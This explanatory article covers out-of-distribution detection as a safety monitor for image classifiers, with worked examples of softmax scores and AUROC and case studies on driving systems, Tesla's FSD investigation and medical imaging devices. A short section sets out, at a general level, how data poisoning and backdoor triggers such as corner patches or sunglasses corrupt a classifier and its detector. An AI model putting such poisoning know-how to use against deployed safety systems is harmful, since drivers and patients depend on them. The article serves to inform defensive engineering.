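# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety layer in vision systems, and how poisoned training data corrupts it

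## Why an image classifier needs a way to refuse

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. In computer vision, the model is often an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Pictures of the kind it learned from are called inliers, and pictures unlike them are called outliers. An outlier detector runs alongside the classifier, measures how unfamiliar each picture is, and rejects any that exceed a set limit. Engineers want a detector wherever a wrong label can hurt somebody, as in automated driving and medical imaging. However, the detector often uses the same network and training data as the classifier, so a person who tampers with the data may corrupt both.

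Developers often assume that the data a system meets in use will come from the same distribution as its training and test data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. The assumption does not hold on public roads, so a vision system used there needs a detector.

### From pixels to a label

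A digital picture reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers. Successive layers of a neural network turn the grid into a shorter list of features, and the last layer combines the features into one number per class, the logit. A large logit for "dog" means that the picture contains much of what set dogs apart from the other classes during training. Logits can take any value, so a final step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities. With K classes and logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

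p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Each p_k lies between 0 and 1, and together they sum to exactly 1. The class with the largest probability becomes the label.

A classifier for cats, dogs and horses cannot answer "none of these", because it divides all of the probability among those three classes. Suppose it is given a photograph of an aeroplane, and the long body against an open background resembles something that separated horses from cats and dogs in training. If the logits are 1.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 4.0 for horse, their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 54.60, which add up to 58.97. Dividing each exponential by this total gives 4.6% cat, 2.8% dog and 92.6% horse, so the classifier labels the aeroplane "horse".

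Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use nearly the same example, an aeroplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier. They explain that training a network only to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what separates both from aircraft. If the aeroplane has a feature that the network uses to tell the two animals apart, the network will confidently label it a cat or a dog.

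Softmax makes this worse in two ways. It depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 5 from all three changes nothing, because the common factor cancels out of the fraction. Logits of −4.0, −4.5 and −1.0, which might suggest that the picture matches nothing on the list very well, still give 92.6% horse. Softmax also exaggerates those differences. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the fast-growing exponential, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead in probability (a lead of 3 becomes a ratio of about 20 to 1). When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

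Replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class removes the forced competition, because all the outputs can be low at once. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, made this change. For logits of −4.0, −4.5 and −1.0, these outputs would be about 2%, 1% and 27%. Engineers could instead add a fourth label, "other", but they would need training pictures for it and can collect only the kinds they think of. Li and colleagues examined an extra "unseen" class along with several other remedies and concluded that none addresses the underlying mismatch.

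### New objects and new conditions

A picture can be unfamiliar because it shows a new kind of thing or a known kind of thing under new conditions. Researchers usually call the first semantic shift and the second covariate shift.

A sofa lying on a motorway is a case of semantic shift. Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, has 19 classes, and sofa is not one of them. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, describes the benchmark Fishyscapes, which adds objects outside those classes to street scenes, including sofas, cats and aircraft. A classifier trained on the 19 classes cannot label such an object correctly, however good it is. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), another road benchmark, defines an anomaly as an image region that cannot receive a correct label because its class was absent from training.

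In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the relation between image and label does not, and the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes. Hodge and colleagues give three examples: a model trained on daytime images that runs at night, fog thicker than the designers expected, and a camera that has begun to blur. In medicine, the common case is a scan from another hospital's machine. Some inputs fall between covariate shift and a new class. A traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training images formally belongs to a known class, but the network may never have learned it.

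By the usual definition, a detector should reject only images of classes the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. *COOkeD* (2025) counts a known class in bad light as an inlier, because the classifier ought to be able to label it. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) likewise hold that a blurry dog is still a dog. They also ran a harder test, in which the detector should accept corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes as well, and found that it posed a significant challenge for every current approach.

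Safety engineers have reason to be dissatisfied with that definition, since a classifier that ought to recognise a pedestrian in fog may fail to. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that some outliers are harmless and some inliers dangerous, and would rather judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches. For a car this seems the better test. Most published detection results nevertheless concern new classes only. (The vocabulary is unsettled too. Ferreira and colleagues reserve "semantic shift" for known classes with odd attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes or an overturned truck, and use "novelty" for a new class.)

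### A score and a threshold

An outlier detector computes an outlier score S(x) from an image x and compares it with a threshold λ. Less familiar images get higher scores. If S(x) is at least λ, the detector rejects the image; otherwise, the system keeps the classifier's label.

The simplest score reuses the softmax output. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline for others to beat. The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the probability of the winning class:

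MSP(x) = the largest of p_1(x), …, p_K(x)

A low MSP suggests an outlier, so the outlier score must rise as MSP falls, for instance S(x) = 1 − MSP(x). The method needs no retraining and no second network. Ten years later, *VOLTA* (2026) still describes it as the simplest and most widely used baseline, although many other scores now use the logits or the network's internal features.

Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that the top probability can still help find outliers, even though it came out at 93% for an aeroplane. It is misleading by itself but useful for ranking images. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave pictures of unrelated scenes an average top probability of 72%. That is far too high for images it could not label correctly, but lower than what it typically gave to images from its own classes.

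Ten invented images show how to measure such a ranking. Five are inliers for the cat, dog and horse classifier and five are outliers, in order of outlier score:

| Image | Kind | MSP | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | inlier | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Cat | inlier | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Dog | inlier | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Aeroplane | outlier | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Cat in shadow | inlier | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sofa | outlier | 0.70 | 0.30 |
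| Lorry | outlier | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Blurred dog | inlier | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Tree | outlier | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boat | outlier | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With λ at 0.20, the detector rejects four of the five outliers but accepts the aeroplane and wrongly rejects the blurred dog. Changing λ trades one kind of error for the other, and no setting gets both of those images right. Li and colleagues attribute such errors to confusing uncertainty about an image's label with whether the image is of a familiar kind at all. A low MSP indicates uncertainty about which label fits, which can happen with an ordinary dog in a poor photograph. The aeroplane gets a high MSP even though it is not of a familiar kind.

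The usual summary of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't require choosing λ. It equals the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random inlier. The table's five outliers and five inliers form 25 pairs. The aeroplane scores above three of the inliers, the sofa and the lorry above four each, and the tree and the boat above all five. The outlier therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random scores give 50% on average. Below 50%, outliers tend to get lower scores than inliers.

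A deployed system needs a threshold, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) defines this as the probability that an inlier raises a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers. With only five outliers, that means catching all five. The threshold must then drop to 0.07 to include the aeroplane, which means the detector also flags the cat in shadow and the blurred dog. These are two of the five inliers, so the false-positive rate is 40%. A detector with an AUROC of 84% can therefore raise more false alarms than most people would accept in a car.

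Papers differ in which class they treat as positive when they calculate this second number. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats inliers as positive, so its false-positive rate is the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers. On the same ten images that rate is 60%, because a threshold high enough to accept the blurred dog also accepts the aeroplane, the sofa and the lorry. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

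Neither number reflects how rare outliers are in practice. If a camera sees one outlier for every thousand inliers, a false-positive rate of 40% means about 400 false alarms for each real detection.

MSP performs moderately well on real benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88% for a CIFAR-10 classifier when the outliers were other small photographs of objects, and 91% when they were plainly different material such as digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, the AUROC was 76% on the harder outliers and 85% on the easier ones. At 76%, given one familiar image and one outlier, MSP ranks them in the wrong order roughly one time in four. The best competing method on the same ImageNet network reached 96% on the easier outliers but only 78% on the harder ones, and no method was best on every dataset. These collections are also visually varied, and according to *Beyond the Class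 Subspace* (2026), detectors that do well on them get worse when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as medical imaging.

### What a rejection sets off

Rejecting an image protects people only if the system has a fallback, which is what it does instead of acting on the classifier's label. A safety monitor is a component that checks another component while it runs and triggers the fallback, and an outlier detector can serve as one. In a clinic, the fallback can be a human reading of the scan. For vehicles, Ferreira and colleagues list a switch to a simpler controller, a handover to the driver and emergency braking, but they find problems with all three. Simple controllers that can manage without machine-learned vision are hard to design, a handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and braking hard on a motorway may be unsafe. The right fallback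 also depends on why the image was unfamiliar. Software can sometimes remove haze from a picture, or a backup sensor can take over from a broken one, and the classifier can then try again. A cleaner image won't help the classifier label an object from a class it never learned, so the fallback for a new class must work without a better prediction.

### When an attacker acts

Fog and fallen furniture cause failures by accident, but people can also cause them on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they take place. In an evasion attack, the model has been trained without interference and is already in use, and the attacker alters an input to change the output, for example by modifying a stop sign so that the classifier labels it a speed limit. In data poisoning,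 the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor attack involves both stages. During training, the attacker plants examples that pair a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the picture, with a label of the attacker's choosing, and the network learns to associate the two. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to an input to produce the planted behaviour. Triggers can also be physical objects, and researchers have used sunglasses and earrings against face recognition.

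Poisoning that damages a model's overall performance usually lowers its accuracy on routine tests, where a developer can notice it. A backdoor can leave those results normal because it activates only when an image contains the trigger, and the test images do not. The outlier detector is exposed to the same attacks. If it uses maximum softmax probability (MSP) as its score, it depends directly on the poisoned network's probabilities.

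## What a driving system does when it rejects what the camera sees

In a driving system, a perception network finds and labels the objects in each camera frame. A safety monitor, which may contain an outlier detector, checks the frame or the network's output. If the monitor finds nothing wrong, the driving software uses the labels to decide whether to steer, brake or carry on. If it raises an alarm, the software takes a recovery action instead, such as emergency braking or handing control to the driver. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors for machine learning don't cover what happens after the monitor flags a problem, and they call for more research on how to bring a complex vehicle back to safety.

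Each step also takes time. A car at 72 km/h travels 20 metres a second, or 2 metres between frames if its camera takes ten frames a second. If the monitor requires five suspicious frames before raising an alarm, the car travels 10 metres in that time. If the system then hands control to a driver who needs two seconds to look up and react, the car travels another 40 metres before the driver brakes. Some detectors run the network several times on each image to check whether its outputs agree, which can be too slow for a moving vehicle.

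### What the monitor has to notice

In simpler machines, a monitor can apply a fixed rule to a sensor reading. An industrial robot can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects, and stop when the margin gets too small. Ferreira and colleagues explain why this rule does not carry over to a car's emergency brake. The laser detects an object ahead but can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and the car should stop for the first and perhaps only slow down for the second. A car that stopped for everything would be of little use. No simple rule about pixel values can identify a pedestrian either. Only the perception network can make that distinction, so the monitor has to check whether the network's output is correct.

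The system can check the camera's view in several ways. Image-processing software can detect water droplets on the lens or abnormal lighting before the network runs. Other monitors examine the network's internal features or output, or compare successive outputs, since a real object should not keep appearing and disappearing from one frame to the next. Researchers have also used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to check whether the network's map of a scene has the right geometry. Lidar is much less useful for checking the labels the network assigns.

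Ferreira and colleagues say a monitor should address the network's ordinary mistakes on familiar scenes, as well as new objects and new conditions. They also include attacks, such as somebody painting black lines on a road so that the network takes them for a lane. They warn that this evasion attack is likely to fool a general-purpose monitor. Their survey treats mislabelled training data as a development problem that good engineering practice should prevent. That is reasonable when the mislabelling is accidental, but it means that nothing checks for deliberate poisoning once the car is on the road.

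### What the car can do after an alarm

The most common recovery design comes from control engineering. A capable but unproven controller drives most of the time, and a simple, trusted one takes over when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Few trusted controllers exist for systems that depend on vision, so designers usually have the system brake or hand control to the driver instead.

Some alarms allow milder responses. A system with a zoom camera could capture the doubtful part of the scene again at higher resolution. If the network can't distinguish between "car" and "truck", the software could use the label "vehicle", which is often all it needs to keep its distance. Ferreira and colleagues suggest this as an extension of existing work, so it is not yet an established technique.

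An alarm can also affect what the next version of the network learns. Companies commonly store large numbers of frames from their vehicles, label them and retrain the network on them. People usually do the labelling, but other models can do it automatically. Frames that a monitor rejected are obvious candidates for retraining, which matters if somebody wants to get bad examples into the training set.

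### A pedestrian brake with a published safety case

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues worked through these choices for a complete system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), and released the code and training images. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians on rural roads. It exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They also wrote a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

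SMIRK uses radar to track objects ahead and estimate the time to collision. Once that time falls below four seconds, a perception network checks the camera image at the object's position for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an outlier detector called a safety cage checks whether the supposed pedestrian resembles the training data. If it does, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The detector serves as a safety cage against ghost braking, in which SMIRK brakes for an animal or a traffic cone that the network takes for a person. The main safety requirement is that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" it is about to hit a pedestrian, and the developers' hazard analysis found two ways to violate it: missing a pedestrian and ghost braking. The developers rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but they also rated the situation as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. They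 gave ghost braking a slightly lower severity, though it can kill, and a very low controllability because a driver has no chance to counteract a sudden full stop.

A rejection in SMIRK therefore means that the car does not brake, which is the reverse of what most people would expect from a safety monitor. This makes wrong rejections dangerous. If a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of plywood looks like nothing in the training images, the network might still recognise a person, but the cage might reject the detection, and the emergency brake would stay off. The developers' reasoning is sound as long as an attentive driver is at the wheel, which is the case for SMIRK because it only assists, but the same design would be hard to defend in a driverless car.

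The cage uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Because it has practised only on the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and others badly. The outlier score is the reconstruction error, for example the average squared difference between the n original pixels x_i and the rebuilt pixels r_i:

S(x) = [(x_1 − r_1)² + … + (x_n − r_n)²] / n

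In an invented example, an image has four pixels with brightness values of 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40. The autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.25, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.45, which gives a score of about 0.002. It rebuilds a second image, with values of 0.90, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.10, as 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.40, which gives a score of about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.01, the cage accepts the first image and rejects the second. A lower threshold would stop more ghosts but also discard more real pedestrians.

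In video, an object's score changes as the car approaches it and may cross the threshold several times. If the system keeps a rejected object rejected, the brake can't switch on and off for the same traffic cone, but one bad frame is enough to disable the brake for a real person, even if every later frame is clear. If any acceptable frame can restore a rejected object, a phantom object has many chances to be accepted.

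SMIRK's performance targets indicate how much error its developers would tolerate. Within 80 metres, the recognition component must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy, and within 50 metres it may miss no more than 7% of them. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. False recognitions must stay at or below 0.1% per image. A car at 72 km/h covers 80 metres in four seconds, or 40 frames, so if errors in successive frames were independent, about 4% of approaches to a harmless object could contain at least one false recognition. Successive frames look much alike, so real errors would cluster and affect fewer approaches. The targets apply only once the radar has reported something on a collision course, which limits the opportunities for ghost braking.

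Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's very restricted setting. They do not extend the claim to a real road, and I would not either.

The developers found that using a simulator particularly limits the value of the negative examples, the objects that are not pedestrians. This is a serious weakness for an outlier detector, since real roads contain many things that nobody thought to model. The safety case also leaves out security. It follows ISO 21448, an automotive standard that covers foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes attacks, and the developers gave security a low priority for that reason.

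### Unknown objects, pixel by pixel

SMIRK only has to decide whether an object is a pedestrian, but a self-driving car must detect anything solid in its path, including objects outside its labeled classes. Its perception network often labels every pixel of the frame as road, car, building and so on, and the outlier detector then gives each pixel its own score. If the network learned only the Cityscapes classes, which don't include dogs, and a dog crosses the road, the dog's pixels should score high and the surrounding asphalt should score low.

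AUROC ignores how rare outliers are, which matters even more when a detector judges single pixels, because unknown objects are usually small. In a frame of about two million pixels, a distant object might cover 2,000. A detector that flags 95% of the object's pixels and only 5% of the others would look excellent by the usual measures. Yet it would flag 1,900 pixels correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of the flagged pixels would belong to the object. Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. Precision is the share of rejections that are correct, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector catches. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, the road benchmarks from the previous section, use this measure. SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole objects, so that a missed small obstacle still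 counts when a large one covers most of the outlier pixels.

A good score on such a benchmark does not show whether the car would have stopped in time, or stopped for no reason. The benchmarks consist of separate images, while a car acts on a stream of them and each action changes what the camera sees next. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which tests on stored images gave more optimistic results than tests in a running simulation, which exposed safety violations that the stored-image tests had missed.

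### Safety against availability

A monitor that rejected every frame would prevent every perception error from causing harm, and the car would never move. Engineers call the ability of a system to do its job availability. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose a way to measure what a monitor adds in safety and what it costs in availability. They give each run a safety score R_S and a mission score R_M, and compare averages over many runs:

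Safety gain = R_S with the monitor − R_S without it

Residual hazard = R_S with perfect perception − R_S with the monitor

Availability cost = R_M without the monitor − R_M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that perception errors cause in the unmonitored system. A good monitor makes safety gain as large a share of that total as possible while keeping the availability cost low.

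They tried this on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. In each run, a pedestrian suddenly stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers repeated the scene 53 times with various faults in the camera image, such as smoke, sun flare, rain and missing blocks of pixels. Their monitor raised an alarm when the image contrast fell too low or when a pedestrian's position changed implausibly between frames, and any alarm stopped the car. They scored the same monitor in two ways:

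| Method of scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in individual frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented and driving time lost | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when scored frame by frame but poor when scored by what happened to the car. At the frame level, it removed about three quarters of the hazard and raised a false alarm in only 6.5% of frames. Without the monitor, 15% of runs had an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents, but availability fell by 80%.

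Availability drops so much because the risk of a false alarm accumulates with every frame. Each run lasted 220 frames, and the first alarm ended the drive. If each frame independently had a 6.5% chance of a false alarm, the car would have about a 74% chance of stopping within the first 20 frames. A false-alarm rate that seems tolerable for single images can therefore make a vehicle nearly unusable.

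The exact figures depend on some simplifications. The simulated car stopped instantly, which probably makes the monitor look better at preventing accidents than it is, and it never set off again after a false alarm, which exaggerates the lost driving time. The experiment also used only one street scene and one crude monitor. More sophisticated monitoring can do much better. Ferreira and colleagues describe an experiment with a taxiing aircraft in which a combination of four monitors prevented every case of the neural network steering off the runway. But a taxiing aircraft can usually brake without much danger, so it has an easier fallback than a car on a motorway.

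Wrong rejections can reduce safety as well as availability. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that must make an emergency landing in a city. A network proposes landing zones, and a monitor examines them at higher resolution and rejects any that contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on individual zones, but only about a third when judged on where the drone came down, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left only worse ones.

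A car's equivalent of the parachute is stopping in its lane, which can be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, in which a Tesla with driver assistance active came to a complete stop in a live freeway lane. Other vehicles struck both cars from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted its account of the crashes as confidential business information, so it is unclear why the cars stopped, and nothing public links the stops to a safety monitor.

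### Tesla's degradation detection

The best public record of a monitor failing in ordinary use concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD can steer, brake and follow a route, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced the monitor, a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust reduce the cameras' visibility too much, and to warn the driver. Tesla has not published how the system computes its score, and nothing in the public record suggests that it checks for unknown objects.

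The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it closed the first stage on March 18, 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in some crashes FSD did not detect that common road conditions had impaired its cameras, and in others it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, too late for the driver to react. In material Tesla supplied, NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception software and the monitor had thus failed in the same conditions. A later section discusses this problem of shared causes.

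Tesla began developing an update to the system on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By the company's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. That is a weak result, because it doesn't mean the update would have prevented those three crashes, and it suggests no benefit in the other six.

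Nobody outside Tesla can calculate from these documents how often the monitor fails. The first stage of the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and the nine crashes could reflect a rare fault or a common one that seldom ends in a collision. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified consistently.

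In March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is the stage that typically precedes a recall. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) added six recent incidents that might be related.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, NHTSA asks Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and how much time then remains before it disengages. For two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the agency requests the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the classification threshold, and the counts of correct and false alarms. These questions suggest a trained classifier with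 a threshold, much like the detectors in research papers, though the letter does not describe how the monitor works.

The letter also covers the tradeoff between safety and availability. NHTSA asks about any change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether the change made the monitor miss more real cases. Raising the detection threshold would do both. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less prominent alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also overlook real ones. NHTSA thinks that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks Tesla to justify several public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that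 "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this claim are less likely to be ready to take over.

Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. Sun glare does not affect radar the way it affects cameras, so radar would give the system another source of evidence. Tesla has taken a different approach and said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which vehicles.

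Neither document mentions an attacker, and no one needed to tamper with the training data for sunlight, fog and dust to get past this monitor. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026. As of early December, the investigation appears to be still open, and no recall has been reported.

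## How medical imaging systems turn away images they were not built for

When a detector rejects a scan, medical imaging software can withhold its result, and staff can retake the scan or ask a doctor to read it. These steps rarely have to happen within seconds, so this fallback is much safer than having a self-driving car brake on a motorway. It still costs money and takes up staff time, and it helps only if the detector rejects the right images.

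### What counts as an outlier in a clinic

The most obvious outliers show the wrong subject or view, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest system or a side view sent to software trained only on front views. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that software without a detector may still produce a diagnosis from such an image. Detectors catch these images fairly easily. In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) identified side views with 97.5% accuracy. The detector in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) was right on 99 of 100 images, half of them brain MRI scans and half irrelevant images such as photographs and X-rays. The test included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI slices, which would have been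 harder to detect.

A picture can also show the right organ and still be useless, because the patient moved or the camera was out of focus.

Images also vary between hospitals. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* describes how a model trained at one large cancer centre may fail in a community hospital with different scanners, settings, contrast agents and patients. This is covariate shift, and by the rule that Zhang and colleagues apply to a blurry image of a dog, a detector should accept such a scan as long as the disease is known. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) disagree in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks. Privacy rules often leave developers with too little data to train a classifier that copes with every scanner, so warning about an unfamiliar scanner may help more than trying again to make the classifier robust.

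The most important outlier is an image of a disease the classifier never learned. The image is sharp, shows the right organ and comes from the usual machine, and only a small part of it looks unusual. A classifier that knows only eczema and acne will give one of those labels to a rare skin cancer, and the patient may get an ointment instead of cancer treatment. Testing a detector on every such disease is impractical, according to *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025), which describes its own detector as one screening component rather than a guarantee of safety. That detector scores only regions that the network has marked as tumour, so it cannot catch a tumour that the network misses completely.

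### A device that refuses some patients

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects the disease in photographs of the eye. It was the first device that the agency allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the device.

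IDx-DR contains two algorithms. One checks the quality of four photographs, two of each eye, and the other looks for disease. If the photographs are out of focus, badly exposed or show the wrong part of the retina, the operator takes them again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eyedrops and gets three more. If those fail as well, the device reports "insufficient quality" and gives no diagnosis.

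Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested this procedure at ten primary-care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). The staff had no experience of eye photography and received four hours of training. An independent reading centre supplied reference diagnoses for 852 patients, and the device gave no result for 33 of them, or about 4%. Around 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the eyedrops.

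The patients without a result were no healthier than the rest. Ten of the 33 had retinopathy serious enough for a referral, compared with 198 of the 819 who got a result. The device correctly flagged 173 of those 198, or 83% of all 208 patients with retinopathy this serious. Referring everyone without a result to an eye specialist would raise the number of these patients who reach one to 183, or 88%, but a clinic that treats "insufficient quality" as "nothing found" would miss all ten.

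This quality check tests whether a photograph is good enough to grade for retinopathy, not whether it is an outlier. A sharp photograph can still show some other disease. Among the 819 patients who passed the check, the reading centre found 11 with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 26 with deposits or tissue loss that can indicate macular degeneration. The device reported no significant retinopathy in 6 of the 11 and 13 of the 26. Those results may have been accurate for retinopathy, but a patient could easily take them to mean that their eyes are healthy. Abràmoff and colleagues note that they did not design the trial to measure performance on other diseases. An outlier detector would have to give those photographs a high score, and the design they describe has no component for that.

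Quality checks can also accept images they should refuse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a screening programme in India where human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes impossible to grade. Cataracts caused or accompanied the problem in 21 of these. The software refused only four eyes, so it gave results for 46 that the human graders could not assess. The review *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* found that most studies left out images that human graders considered ungradable, so they would not reveal this problem.

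### Diseases missing from the training data

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) built a detector for diseases absent from its training data. They started with 14,427 skin cases that medical assistants had photographed with ordinary digital cameras. The 26 most common conditions made up about 80% of cases and served as inliers. The other 199 conditions, some with a single case each, were the outliers. The researchers put 68 of these rare conditions in the training data, used 66 for tuning and kept 65 for the final test, so every outlier in the test was a disease that had not been used in training or tuning.

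A simple design would put all the rare training conditions under one label, "other". Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 its own label, alongside the 26 common ones, and added up the rare labels' probabilities to get the outlier score:

S(x) = p_27(x) + p_28(x) + … + p_94(x)

An unseen disease can get a high score without closely resembling any one rare condition, because the score is the sum of the probabilities assigned to the rare conditions. If the disease slightly resembles five of them and each gets a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.5. An extra term in the training objective pushed up this sum for images of any rare disease.

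| Method | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| One "other" label | 75.6% | 72.3% |
| 68 rare labels and the extra term | 79.4% | 65.9% |
| Five such networks combined | 83.0% | 61.4% |

Even with this improvement, the best version would reject about three in five familiar cases to catch 95% of the unseen diseases. The improvement also depends on having many rare diseases to train on. With 17 rare conditions in the training data, a single network reached an AUROC of only 73.1%, and its AUROC was still rising at 68 conditions. A hospital with few labelled rare cases could expect worse detection. The combined networks did better on conditions that can kill or permanently impair a patient, with an AUROC of 89.2%, though the test included only 64 such cases.

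Roy and colleagues also assigned penalties to the errors, and a dermatologist checked the values. A wrong diagnosis had a penalty of 1, and refusing a familiar case had a penalty of 0.5, because the user could still consult a doctor. The total penalty was lowest when the detector caught 92% of the outliers. However, outliers made up 44% of the test cases, compared with about 20% of the full collection. When outliers are rarer, more of the refusals are needless, so the threshold with the lowest total penalty would probably be more lenient.

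OpenMIBOOD compares 24 detection methods on three tasks: finding dividing cells in tissue slides, naming the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and recognising Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI. On the harder outliers, which included scans of brains with strokes or tumours, MSP had an average AUROC of 53%, little better than chance. When the outliers for the surgical task were images of bowel polyps and videos of cataract surgery, its AUROC was 33%, well below chance.

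For example, when the classifier labelled something a "grasper" in the kind of video it was trained on, its average top probability was 79%. In videos of robotic surgery on pigs, it gave the same label to many instruments it had never learned, with an average top probability of 94%. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to use this label for instruments that don't clearly belong to any other class.

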